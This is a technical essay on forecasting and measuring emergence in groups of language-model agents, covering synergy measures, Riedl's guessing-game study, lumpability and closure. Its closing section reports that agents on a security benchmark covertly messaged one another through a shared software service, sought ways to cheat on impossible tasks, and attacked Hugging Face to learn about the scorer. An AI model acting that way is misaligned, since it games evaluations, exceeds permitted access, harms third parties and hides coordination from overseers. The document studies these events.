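A tester therefore has to compare the forecast directly with real groups. Most of the following checks come from Itkin's recommendations.

1. **Decide what counts as success beforehand.** The tester should name the group-level variable, the number of rounds and the largest acceptable error before fitting anything. Otherwise it is easy to find some measure on which the surrogate does well.

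2. **Run the surrogate on its own output.** It should start with only the information that will be available in use. A forecast made after watching three real rounds is a different task from one made at the start. For Qwen on the 24 new statements, adding past opinions reduced the squared error by 11.8% in the first task and had no clear effect in the second.

3. **Keep back whatever will be new.** If the surrogate has to work on new questions, whole questions must stay out of the fitting, and the same goes for new networks, group sizes and models. The margin of error should come from differences between questions or runs, not between agents in the same run.

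4. **Use enough real runs and a suitable score.** The older data had only two to four usable runs of each group, which is too few to show how much its outcomes vary. The score matters too. Suppose a group ends unanimously at +1 in 90% of runs and at −1 in the rest. The true average is 0.8, but a forecast of 0.8 has an average absolute error of 0.36, while a false forecast of +1 scores better, at 0.20. Squared error ranks them correctly, at 0.36 and 0.40.

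5. **Compare it with simple baselines that have the same information.** One baseline assumes that nobody changes. Another, the two-state model, uses only two probabilities: how often agents that say yes will say yes again, and how often agents that say no will switch. It ignores the network entirely. Itkin estimated both probabilities from the first three rounds of each Qwen run and forecast the next three. The squared error was 0.0135, compared with 0.144 for a network surrogate that he had adjusted using the same three rounds. In terms of the share of agents saying yes, these correspond to typical errors of about 6 and 19 percentage points.

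## Measuring information that only the group carries

The success of Itkin's two-state model suggests that a group-level variable can sometimes predict its own future better than detailed facts about individuals can. Information theory offers a way to measure this by separating the information about a group's next state that single agents carry from the information that only several agents carry together.

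### Mutual information and its parts

Uncertainty comes in units called bits. The result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a result that is already certain has none. The *mutual information* between $X$ and $Y$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ that comes from learning $X$:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ beforehand and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the letter game, Llama 3.1 agents that had played one round almost always copied their partner's letter. If partners name each letter half the time, learning the partner's letter gives about 0.88 bits about the agent's next one.

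The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ can be zero because they are unrelated, but also because $Y$ never varies. If every group settles on the letter A, no variable can give information about which letter a group will choose, because there is no uncertainty to reduce.

Suppose two agents each vote yes or no by tossing a fair coin, and a harness raises an alarm if the votes differ. The alarm is the exclusive-or of two fair bits.

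| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Off |
| No | Yes | On |
| Yes | No | On |
| Yes | Yes | Off |

Someone who knows only that agent 1 voted yes still has a 50% chance of guessing the alarm correctly, and the same is true for agent 2's vote. Each vote alone gives 0 bits of information about the alarm, but both together give 1 bit.

*Partial information decomposition*, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts. *Redundant* information is available from either source, each source may have some *unique* information, and *synergistic* information is available only from both together. These satisfy

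$$\begin{aligned}I(X_1;Y)&=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1,\\ I(X_2;Y)&=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_2,\\ I(X_1,X_2;Y)&=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn}.\end{aligned}$$

In the alarm example, the left-hand sides are 0, 0 and 1. None of the parts can be negative, so the redundant and unique parts are all zero and the synergy is 1 bit. (Synergy in this sense has nothing to do with whether a group performs well, unlike Fan and colleagues' use of the word.)

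Usually the answer is less clear, because there are three equations and four unknowns. Solving them requires a rule for redundancy, and researchers disagree about which one to use. Suppose the harness instead releases software only if both agents vote yes. Together the two votes give 0.811 bits about the release, and each vote alone gives 0.311. A common rule sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-vote values. This gives 0.311 bits of redundancy, even though the votes are independent, and 0.5 bits of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) works through the same case with a definition of synergy that counts only what someone could disclose about the release without revealing anything about either single vote. That definition gives 0.311 bits of synergy. A number for synergy therefore means little unless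 the researcher names the rule used.

### The Ψ criterion

With more agents, the number of parts grows faster than exponentially. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, therefore proposed a practical criterion that needs only ordinary mutual information and no rule for redundancy. Let $X_t^j$ be the state of agent $j$ at time $t$, and let $V_t$ be a group-level variable that depends on those states. Then

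$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{j=1}^{n}I(X_t^j;V_{t+1}).$$

The first term is the information that the variable's present value gives about its next value. The sum is the total of the information that each agent gives individually about that next value. If $\Psi$ is above zero, the agents must carry synergistic information about the group's future, and Rosas and colleagues call the variable causally emergent. By "causal" they mean predictive, so researchers can calculate $\Psi$ from a log without intervening.

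Suppose two agents vote at random in every round, except that the number of yes votes stays odd if it was odd and even if it was even. This is a version in time of Bar-Yam's parity example. Let $V$ be the parity, meaning whether the number is odd or even. The present parity determines the next one, which is worth 1 bit. A single vote says nothing about the parity, so the sum is zero and

$$\Psi=1-(0+0)=1.$$

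If the parity persists only 90% of the time, $\Psi$ falls to 0.53.

Next take ten agents that all hold the same vote, which was chosen by a coin toss at the start and never changes. Let $V$ be the shared vote. It predicts itself perfectly, but so does each of the ten copies:

$$\Psi=1-10\times1=-9.$$

By this measure, ten agents are furthest from emergence when they coordinate perfectly. If both letters won equally often across runs, a group of 24 agents in the letter game that agreed on a letter and never changed it would score $-23$.

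Rosas and colleagues state that a score below zero is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it. This happened in their simulated flocks of ten birds, with the centre of the flock as $V$. When the birds did not avoid one another, they circled together and the centre was easy to predict, but $\Psi$ was negative because the individual birds were so informative about it. At moderate avoidance, $\Psi$ was positive. When avoidance was strong, the flock broke up and the centre became hard to predict, so the criterion was again not met.

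*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this double counting. The simplest correction adds back $n-1$ times the information that all $n$ agents share. For the ten copies, this adds $9\times1$ bit and raises the score from $-9$ to 0. More detailed corrections also account for information that only some of the agents share, but they require more computation, and all of them need a rule for redundancy.

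Zero is the correct value for synergy here, because anyone who knows one of the ten votes knows them all. But this means that perfect agreement won't count as emergent, however good the estimate is. The criterion detects agents that complement one another, and a group can be tightly coordinated without that.

### Synergy without interaction

A positive score has the opposite problem. Suppose two agents run on separate computers and never learn of each other's existence. Each tosses a coin once and repeats that vote in every round. Let $V$ be the number of yes votes, which is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. It never changes, so its present value gives 1.5 bits about its next value. Each vote alone gives 0.5 bits, since it leaves the other vote unknown. Therefore

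$$\Psi=1.5-(0.5+0.5)=0.5.$$

The synergy is real, because nobody can work out the total from one vote. But it comes from how the total combines the votes, and the agents have not influenced each other.

Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, found the same thing in a model of random walkers, points that take random steps along a line. With the average position as $V$, $\Psi$ was positive for a large group of unconnected walkers. Joining neighbouring walkers with weak springs lowered $\Psi$, because each walker then gave more information about the average. They suggest calling such a variable "statistically autonomous" instead of emergent.

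So $\Psi$ cannot replace the comparison between connected and separated agents. If a swarm scores 0.5, a tester still has to measure what the same agents score when they run separately.

### Ten agents guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these measures to language-model agents in a game that rewards agents for complementing one another. In each round, ten agents each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. Every agent then learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents saw their own past guesses but nobody else's, could not send messages and did not know the group's size.

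Identical agents are bad at this game. If all ten guess 17, the total is 170, and if all ten guess 18, it is 180, so they keep swinging between too low and too high and never reach 173. To reach it, some agents have to behave differently from others, for example with seven guessing 17 and three guessing 18.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a short character description, such as a Serbian engineer who works on quantum computers. In the third condition, agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds.

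He recorded each agent's guess relative to an equal share of the target, sorted the values into two bins, high and low, and used the group's total error as $V$. He then calculated three things:

- $\Psi$, as defined above.
- The synergy in each pair of agents, meaning what their present guesses jointly give about their next guesses and neither gives alone. The group's score was the median over all pairs.
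- The gain from triplets, meaning how much more three agents' guesses give about the next group error than the best pair among them does.

The raw scores mean little by themselves, so Riedl compared them with scores from shuffled records. One shuffle cut the record into short blocks of rounds and rearranged the blocks. This destroys most of the order in time but keeps guesses from the same round together. Another swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which leaves each round's total unchanged but removes any lasting differences between agents.

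In Riedl's main tests, both $\Psi$ and the pair synergy were higher in the original records than in the shuffled ones. Agents also settled into different habits, with some guessing consistently higher than others. This happened in more groups when the agents had personas, and in the most groups with the theory-of-mind prompt. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group.

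### How strong the evidence is

Only about 3.5% of the 600 groups had a $\Psi$ significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Yet when Riedl combined the p-values of all the groups with Fisher's method, the combined p-value was below $10^{-16}$. These results are compatible because Fisher's method can detect a small shift in the same direction across many groups. For example, if every one of 600 groups had a p-value of 0.25, none would be significant, but the combined p-value would be about $10^{-17}$.

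The combined test is therefore evidence that real records in general differ slightly from shuffled ones. It does not identify any particular group as emergent or show what causes the difference. Weak synergy would produce it, but so might any other pattern that the shuffle destroys. For instance, agents that each react to the latest feedback create a pattern over time even if they do not complement one another.

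Pair synergy was significant in more groups, about 32%. But this measure can also be positive for agents that do not interact, such as the two agents described earlier that each repeat their own first vote. Together, their votes give 2 bits of information about their next two votes, and each vote alone gives 1 bit. Under both redundancy rules that Riedl used, 1 of the 2 bits is redundant, which leaves 1 bit of synergy. Liardi and colleagues found the same equal split between redundancy and synergy for two independent walkers.

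Riedl tried to remove such effects before calculating the scores. One method subtracted each agent's linear trend over time. A stricter one subtracted the guesses of a simple program that only follows the feedback by binary search. When he sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two, the methods gave opposite answers about pair synergy:

| What Riedl subtracted | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
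|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | p = 0.0004 | p = 0.000003 | p = 0.991 |
| Binary-search program | p = 0.999 | p = 0.896 | p = 0.025 |

Riedl argues that the binary-search baseline isolates what he wants to measure, so the theory-of-mind groups are the ones with real complementarity. This is reasonable, since the baseline is closer to what uncoordinated agents would do. But the claim then depends on a p-value of 0.025, one of many in the paper, and on a choice of method that reverses the conclusion.

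Three agents' guesses together gave almost no more information about the next error than the best pair's guesses did. The gain was around zero in the persona and theory-of-mind conditions. It was slightly positive in the plain condition ($p=0.026$), but there the three guesses gave hardly any information about the error. Under the theory-of-mind prompt they were informative, but the best pair's guesses were equally so. Riedl compares this to mean-field theory, because agents that receive feedback only about the total respond to the group as a whole and cannot form ties with particular partners. If he is right, a tester might be able to forecast the behaviour of the group with the best evidence of coordination from a single agent's responses.

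The conditions also did not differ significantly in how often groups found the number. Riedl looked for an indirect benefit. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better ($p=0.014$), which fits his view that a team needs a common aim as well as different roles. He estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt improved success slightly by raising synergy, but the 95% interval for this effect just reached zero ($p=0.053$). He did not try to show that ten agents do better than one.

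### Errors from short records

A game ends when the group finds the number, so many of Riedl's records are short, and short records distort measures of information. The simplest estimate uses observed frequencies in place of true probabilities. In a short record, some combinations appear more often than others by chance, and the estimate counts those differences as a pattern.

If two agents vote by coin toss in every round, their present votes give no information about their next ones. The pair has four possible states in each round, which makes 16 combinations of present and next state. With only 20 observations, the simple estimate of this information averages about 0.4 bits instead of 0. The estimate for each agent alone averages about 0.13 bits, so a large part of the false information looks like synergy.

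The same error pushes $\Psi$ the other way. With 20 observations and two bins, each term in the formula is too high by about 0.04 bits. Since the formula adds one such term and subtracts ten, ten coin-tossing agents would score about $-0.3$.

Riedl reduced these errors by using only two bins, adding half an imaginary observation to every combination so that none was empty, and subtracting the median score of the shuffled records. This subtraction can contribute more to the corrected score than the group's original score does. With two bins, $\Psi$ cannot exceed 1, but the highest corrected score was 4.88, so the shuffled median for that group must have been below $-3.8$. Most groups were far less extreme, and the median corrected score was between 0.07 and 0.19, depending on what Riedl subtracted beforehand.

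Record length also depends on success, because groups that fail keep playing. This gives them more time to develop roles, which could make synergy look like a cause of failure. Riedl therefore repeated the $\Psi$ test on early rounds only. With the first 15 rounds, the combined test was still significant overall, though not quite for the persona groups. With the first ten, it was significant only for the theory-of-mind groups ($p=0.028$).

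He also ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models:

| Model | Groups that found the number | Combined p, pair synergy | Combined p, Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5–14% | below 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53–61% | below 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60–75% | below 0.001 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51–71% | below 0.001 | 0.0002 |

(The ranges cover the three conditions.) Pair synergy passed the combined test with all four models, but $\Psi$ passed with only two. Gemini's groups were the most successful of the four, but their $\Psi$ failed the combined test, although a separate test of whether the typical corrected score is above zero was clearly positive for Gemini in two conditions. Qwen3 agents often got stuck in endless reasoning when the feedback seemed inconsistent. Some overlooked that the other agents' guesses could be changing too, while some considered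 this but could not settle on a guess without knowing what the other agents would do. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. Current models are much stronger than any of these five and might find it easier to take on different roles.

### Should every claim of emergence rest on synergy?

Riedl and Rosas want to make synergy the standard for all claims of emergence. In their view, a system's behaviour is emergent "only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes". They argue that AI researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" for very different things, from interactions inside a neural network to teams that outscore their members, and that nobody can compare or refute such claims without a common definition. They apply their definition to parts of a single model, groups of agents, and people working with an AI.

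Riedl and Rosas answer four objections. The most practical is that simpler measures would do, since a full decomposition needs a lot of data and is infeasible for six or more sources. They agree that researchers should keep using simpler measures. But ordinary mutual information doesn't separate redundancy from synergy, and they think the decomposition is needed to interpret it, even when nobody can calculate all the parts.

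A related objection is that existing summary measures work just as well. The O-information, for example, gives the balance of redundancy and synergy in a group as a single number. One reply, which is correct, is that such a measure still relies on the distinction between redundancy and synergy. A single number also hides cases in which both are large.

Others object that network science already has tools for interactions among three or more parts. Riedl and Rosas reply that these tools describe the structure of the interactions but not what kind of information the parts carry about a chosen outcome. The distinction is fair, but it is a reason to use both approaches, not to define emergence by one of them.

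The last objection is that neural networks, swarms and human-AI teams have too little in common for one theory. The reply is that the similarity is real if ideas from one field lead to successful predictions in another, and only an analogy if they don't. This depends on future evidence, since the five conjectures proposed to test it are mostly untested so far.

None of the four replies deals with the ten copies. On Riedl and Rosas's definition, a group that has reached complete and lasting agreement is not emergent, because one member gives all the information there is. Yet Ashery and colleagues' letter game is one of the clearest examples of what people call emergence in AI groups. Riedl and Rosas could consistently say that such a group is integrated but redundant, and that this deserves its own name, but then their definition covers only part of what people want to know about swarms. For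 example, a thousand agents that all make the same mistake may matter more than a thousand with complementary roles.

They acknowledge that their standard also leaves the researcher to choose the parts, the outcome, the time between measurements and the redundancy rule. They recommend that researchers report all of these choices, try at least one alternative for each, and test their software on simple cases with known answers, such as exclusive-or. This would make claims much easier to check, even for people who don't accept the definition.

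### Synergy in a group whose rules are known

Rosas and colleagues describe a variable like the persistent parity as having "a life of its own", because it predicts its own future even though no single vote predicts anything. This does not by itself show that the group's behaviour cannot be reduced to that of its members.

We can test that inference by writing rules that produce the behaviour. In each round, agent A votes at random. Agent B then reads A's new vote and both votes from the previous round, and votes to keep the number of yeses odd if it was odd and even if it was even. Each vote on its own still looks like a coin toss, and $\Psi$ is 1 bit, the maximum for a variable with two values. But anyone who reads B's rule can deduce that the parity will never change, so it is not strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense. It is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense either, because we can know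 the parity after a million rounds without simulating them.

$\Psi$ can also be positive where no shortcut to simulation is known. Rosas and colleagues made pairs of moving patterns, such as gliders, collide on small boards in the Game of Life, and used the types of pattern present as $V$. They ran each board for 1,000 steps and got a $\Psi$ of 0.58. The game's rules are complete, so this behaviour can also be derived from them, though perhaps only by simulation. A positive $\Psi$ therefore doesn't show whether deriving a behaviour requires simulation.

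A positive $\Psi$ cannot be evidence for strong emergence of Carroll and Parola's Type 3. Rosas and colleagues require that $V$ add nothing to a prediction once the complete state of all the parts is known, and Type 3 emergence would violate that requirement. The criterion compares the group with its members taken one at a time, and information missing from every member can still be present in all of them together. Rosas and colleagues say that their theory concerns predictive power and is unrelated to Chalmers's idea of strong emergence.

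Synergy can occur even when the simplest kind of reduction works. The two agents that never met had a $\Psi$ of 0.5, yet everything they did can be derived from their behaviour in isolation. Reducing the behaviour of Riedl's groups takes a little more information. Each agent's prompt contained only its instructions, its own past guesses and the shared feedback, so the probability of each guess depended only on these. A tester who knew those probabilities for every possible history could simulate the ten agents and reproduce any synergy in their records.

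High synergy can still be a sign that a model of the agents is incomplete. Suppose a tester knows only how agents A and B each respond to earlier rounds. Both appear to vote at random, so a simulation that draws their votes separately predicts that the parity will change half the time. If the real parity never changes, the simulation must be missing a connection between the agents within a round. In this example, B can see A's new vote. In a real swarm, the connection might be a shared file or a step in the harness.

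## Testing whether a group-level description stands on its own

A group-level description stands on its own if details about individual agents would not improve a forecast of it. For example, the number of agents that say yes passes this test if knowing which agents say yes would not help to forecast that number. The test differs from the Ψ criterion. Ten agents that permanently share one vote score −9 on Ψ, but their shared vote stands on its own because details about individuals add nothing to a forecast of it.

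### When configurations can be merged

A *Markov chain* is a process in which the present state alone determines the probability of each next state. A group of agents without memories is a Markov chain if its state lists every agent's opinion. With two opinions, $N$ agents have $2^N$ such configurations, so a forecaster would like to merge them into a few sets. *Lumpability* is the condition under which the merged process is still a Markov chain, wherever it starts. Let $P(x,y)$ be the probability of moving from configuration $x$ to configuration $y$. All members of a merged set $A$ must have the same chance of moving to each set $B$:

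$$\sum_{y\in B}P(x,y)=\sum_{y\in B}P(x',y)\quad\text{for all }x,x'\text{ in }A.$$

The voter model, a standard model of opinions, gives a small example. In each step, chance picks one agent, which then copies a randomly chosen contact. Three agents have eight configurations, and merging them by the number of yeses leaves four sets. Suppose that exactly one agent says yes:

| Contacts | Who says yes | Count rises to 2 | Count falls to 0 | Count stays at 1 |
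|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can copy everyone | Any agent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A line of three | The middle agent | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A line of three | An agent at the end | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

When every agent can copy every other, it makes no difference which agents say yes, so the number saying yes is enough to predict how that number is likely to change. In the line of three, the number is four times as likely to rise when the only agent saying yes is in the middle as when it is at an end, because both of the others copy the middle agent.

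This failure is easy to miss in data. If each agent in the line is equally likely to be the one that says yes, the count rises, falls or stays the same with probability 1/3 each, exactly as in the fully mixed group. But in the line, the count's history also affects these odds. When only the middle agent says yes, the count always changes at the next step. An observer who sees the count stay at 1 therefore knows that an end agent says yes, and should lower the probability of a rise from 1/3 to 1/6. The count has a memory, although none of the agents does. Banisch, Lima and Araújo (2012) point out in *Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models* that merging can produce very long or even infinite memories of this kind.

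The remedy is to merge fewer states. In the line, swapping the two end agents changes nothing, so the forecaster only needs to track the middle agent's opinion and the number of yeses at the ends, which gives six sets of states. Banisch and colleagues use such symmetries to find mergers that work. Their conclusion that the forecaster has to track every agent when there is no symmetry is slightly too strong, because if two agents copy only each other, their opinions form a Markov chain however irregular the contacts among the rest of the group are.

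For large, fully mixed groups the saving is enormous. Banisch, Lima and Araújo (2011), in *Agent Based Models and Opinion Dynamics as Markov Chains*, show that if $k$ of $N$ agents say yes, the count rises by one with probability

$$p(k)=\frac{k(N-k)}{N^2}$$

and falls by one with the same probability. (In this version an agent may also draw itself, and then nothing changes.) For 100 agents, 101 counts replace about $10^{30}$ configurations. The group ends unanimously at yes with probability $k/N$, and from an even split it takes about 6,900 steps on average to become unanimous. Nobody has to simulate an agent to work this out.

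The same reasoning applies to De Marzo and colleagues' language-model agents, which had no memory and saw a list of everyone's opinions. If all the agents are identical and respond only to how many supporters each opinion has, those counts determine the chance of every change. The counts are no longer enough if some agents are committed to one opinion. The forecaster then needs a separate count for each type of agent, because ten supporters that never change their minds are different from ten that might.

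Differences between agents do not always matter, though. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) models debates with several types of agent, each with its own bias. All the agents update at the same time, and each one's next opinion depends on the group average but not on its own previous opinion. Since it doesn't matter which type held which opinion, the current average is enough to forecast the next one.

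A merger can work and still leave too many states to use. In the letter game, the agents are identical and meet at random, so the number of agents with each possible memory is enough to describe the group. This is the finite version of Flint and colleagues' equations. For 24 agents with 1,365 possible memories, counting this way reduces about $2\times10^{75}$ configurations to about $3\times10^{51}$.

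### Effective information

Lumpability requires only that a merged description predict its own future states as well as the detailed description would. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the stronger claim that a merged description can contain more causal information than the detailed one, which he calls causal emergence. The original theory measures causal information with *effective information*. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) defines this as the mutual information between interventions and their effects when an experimenter sets the system to each of its states with equal probability.

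Take a team that uses one of four plans each day. Plans 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable, and a team using any of them picks one of the three at random for the next day. A team using plan 4 keeps it forever. If an experimenter assigns each plan with probability 1/4, each plan is also equally likely on the next day, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing today's plan removes all of this for plan 4 but leaves $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits for the other three. The effective information is

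$$2-\tfrac34\log_2 3\approx0.81\text{ bits}.$$

Merging plans 1, 2 and 3 into one state called "rotating" leaves two states, rotating and fixed. A rotating team keeps rotating and a fixed team stays fixed, so today's state determines tomorrow's. If the experimenter assigns each state with probability 1/2, the effective information is 1 bit, and the merged description is better according to the theory.

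*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) explains such gains by separating the size of a description from its effectiveness. Merging always reduces the size, but it can remove enough noise to raise the effectiveness by a larger factor. Here, the size halves from 2 bits to 1, while the effectiveness more than doubles, from about 41% to 100%.

The gain depends on a change in the experiment, however. An experimenter who assigns "rotating" half the time still has to choose one of the three plans. If she chooses evenly, plans 1 to 4 have probabilities of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. With those weights, the uncertainty about tomorrow's plan is 1.79 bits, of which 0.79 remain after learning today's, so the detailed description also gives

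$$1.79-0.79=1\text{ bit}.$$

This holds generally, because merging states discards information and so cannot increase the mutual information between today's state and tomorrow's if the weights stay the same. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports a related criticism from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that there is no gain if the states are weighted by how often they actually occur.

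Hoel and his co-author reply in that paper that mutual information under observed frequencies is not traditionally a measure of causation, so the lack of a gain there matters less. They also find gains with all the other measures of causation they tried, particularly when the detailed level is noisy. Even with observed weights, some individual transitions can gain, though the average does not. In the example with four plans, however, no individual transition gains, because with the matched weights every possible transition carries exactly 1 bit in both descriptions.

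The first reply is a reasonable defence of using interventions, but it does not explain why the interventions should change when the description does. *When the map is better than the territory* accepts that weighting merged states equally can mean weighting the detailed ones unequally. The extra 0.19 bits therefore reflect a difference between two experiments, and are poor evidence that the merged level has more causal power. In their 2020 paper on Ψ, Rosas and colleagues add that effective information may count transitions that the system never makes. In the letter game, equal weights would put a lot of weight on memories that hardly any agent has once a group agrees.

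In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) revises the theory and lists the first version's reliance on effective information as one of its two unresolved problems. He argues that effective information underestimates causal emergence rather than exaggerating it. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later work by other researchers, who instead added the condition that merged states must also predict the detailed ones to a stated accuracy. This prevents a merger from scoring well by discarding most of what happens.

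None of this affects forecasts of whether the team will rotate. All three interchangeable plans always lead back to "rotating", so the merged chain is lumpable for any choice of weights.

### Dynamical independence and closure

Few real groups satisfy lumpability exactly, and a tester may not know the transition probabilities. *Dynamical independence* puts the question in terms of information. Compare the uncertainty about a variable's next value, given its own past, with the uncertainty given the past of every agent:

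$$D=H(V_{t+1}\mid\text{past of }V)-H(V_{t+1}\mid\text{past of all agents}).$$

The variable is dynamically independent if $D=0$, and a small $D$ means that looking at individuals helps only a little in predicting it. In the line of three agents, suppose the count has just started at 1 and each agent is equally likely to be the one that says yes. The uncertainty about the next count is 1.58 bits if we don't know which agent it is and 1.28 bits on average if we do, a difference of about 0.31 bits. If the count then stays at 1, the difference falls to zero, because an end agent must be saying yes and the two ends behave alike.

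Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, start from the same condition, which they call *information closure*, and apply it to forecasts of any length. They compare a group that satisfies this condition to a computer running software, where the result of the command c = a + b depends on the values of a and b but not on what each electron in the chip is doing.

They then define two further kinds of closure:

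- **Causal closure.** Sort all possible histories of the group variable into classes that give the same forecast of its future. Then do the same with complete histories of the agents, still forecasting only the group variable. The variable is causally closed if the two sets of classes match one to one.
- **Computational closure.** Sort the agents' complete histories again, but this time by their forecasts of all the agents' futures. The variable is computationally closed if merging these more detailed classes gives the classes based on its own history.

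Rosas and colleagues prove that causal and information closure always occur together. For a variable that depends only on the agents' present states, they also guarantee computational closure, but computational closure does not guarantee them. Suppose agent A votes by coin toss in every round, agent B repeats A's previous vote, and the group variable is B's vote. B's past votes look like a series of coin tosses, so every history gives the same forecast and there is only one class. Merging all the detailed classes produces that one class, so the variable is computationally closed. But A's present vote determines B's next one, so the variable is not informationally or causally closed.

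If the recorded details leave out something important, such as a shared file, matching classes show only that the recorded details don't improve the forecast. Rosas and colleagues accept that their definition supports causal conclusions about interventions only if the system is fully observed, or if the measured probabilities stay the same when someone intervenes.

One example is a simulation of refugees moving between camps. Under certain conditions, the current number of people in each camp is enough to predict the later numbers. The computation needed then depends mainly on the number of camps, and much less on the number of people. Counting the agents on each task might similarly reduce the computation needed to simulate a swarm of identical agents that move between tasks.

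A group-level variable can be informationally closed even if it can't be forecast well. If 24 agents each toss a coin in every round, the number of yeses is closed because information about the individuals doesn't help to predict it, but information about the group doesn't help either. Rosas and colleagues recognise this weakness of relying on information closure alone. In their framework, all histories of such a variable fall into one class, which marks it as computationally trivial.

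The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. Over three rounds, ten agents with two possible actions have $2^{30}$, or about a billion, possible individual histories, while the number of yeses has only 1,331 possible histories. A tester could easily estimate forecasts from the group's history without ever seeing most of the individual histories. Rosas and colleagues say that applying the theory to data from large systems is not straightforward for this reason. Someone who knows the agents' rule can calculate the probabilities instead of estimating them from data.

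### Groups of language-model agents

No one appears to have published a test of dynamical independence or of these kinds of closure in a group of language-model agents, or a calculation of effective information for such a group. Riedl and Rosas mention dynamical independence only as an approach that complements their own.

The closest work seems to be *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), which studies agreement in conversations between language models. Individual conversations vary a great deal, but in aggregate a Markov process approximates how agreement develops. The paper also reports a matching pattern in the models' internal representations. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants a simple description, but they don't test closure, because an average over many separate conversations is not a variable of one connected swarm. A series can also look like a Markov chain even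 when individual details would improve the forecast, as in the example of A's coin tosses and B's votes.

Itkin's surrogates come closer to a test. Adding the opinions of an agent's contacts reduced the error in forecasts of the group average by about 10%, so the group average alone was probably not quite enough. But this comparison depends on the quality of the surrogates, since a poor model may fail to use a detail that matters.

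A more direct test would use the definition of lumpability. The tester prepares two groups that have the same value of the group variable but whose individuals differ, runs each group many times and compares the outcomes. In the letter game, both groups might have 12 agents that have just named M. These agents could have five past successes with M in one group and only one in the other. If M wins 70% of runs in the first group and 50% in the second, about 93 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. A detected difference would indicate that the share of agents naming M is not enough to predict the outcome. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the share is enough, because the tester might have varied the wrong detail.

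### Weak emergence and monitoring

A group-level description can be self-sufficient even when everything in it follows from the agents. The formula for $p(k)$ in the voter model needs only the count, but Banisch and colleagues derived it from the rule that agents copy one another. Closure lets a forecaster who has the group's rule ignore the individuals, but it is not evidence of strong emergence, because that rule may still come entirely from the individuals.

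A group-level description can stand on its own whether or not the behaviour is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. The chance that a voter-model group ends unanimously at yes is not weakly emergent, because $k/N$ gives it without a simulation. But a group-level rule can be so complicated that the only way to find out where it leads is to apply it step by step, as with some of Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grained automata. Behaviour governed by such a rule can be both self-sufficient at the group level and weakly emergent.

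With closure, someone monitoring a swarm may need only one number per round to forecast how that number will change. Closure also simplifies interventions. In a fully mixed voter-model group of three where everyone says no, switching any one agent to yes gives a 1/3 chance of ending with unanimous yes. In the line, switching the middle agent gives a 1/2 chance and switching an end agent gives only 1/4, so an operator who watches only the count cannot tell how much a switch will improve the chance of unanimous yes.

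The monitor can also check whether the number of yeses two rounds ago helps to predict the next number, even when the present number is known. If it does, the present number is no longer an adequate variable on its own. This could happen if agents that used to read everyone's messages began to follow a few particular accounts. Passing the check does not establish closure, since B's votes would pass it too. Closure also applies only to the chosen variable, so the share of agents that support a plan may satisfy it while one of those agents is deleting files.

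## Judging a swarm from its records

After a swarm has acted, investigators can no longer plan a comparison between connected and separated agents, so they work from logs. Good logs let them trace where a behaviour first appeared, count the agents that came up with it without seeing it elsewhere, and replay an agent with and without the messages it received. They can also look for the behaviour in earlier tests of single agents and in the model's training.

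### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws, and intended each agent to work alone. Some found they could leave one another messages through a shared service for installing software, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI then invited in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

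ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by the permitted method, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had such tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR had an AI label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classed 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as mentioning an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers or the collective. The labels overlap, and the investigators did not check them in detail.

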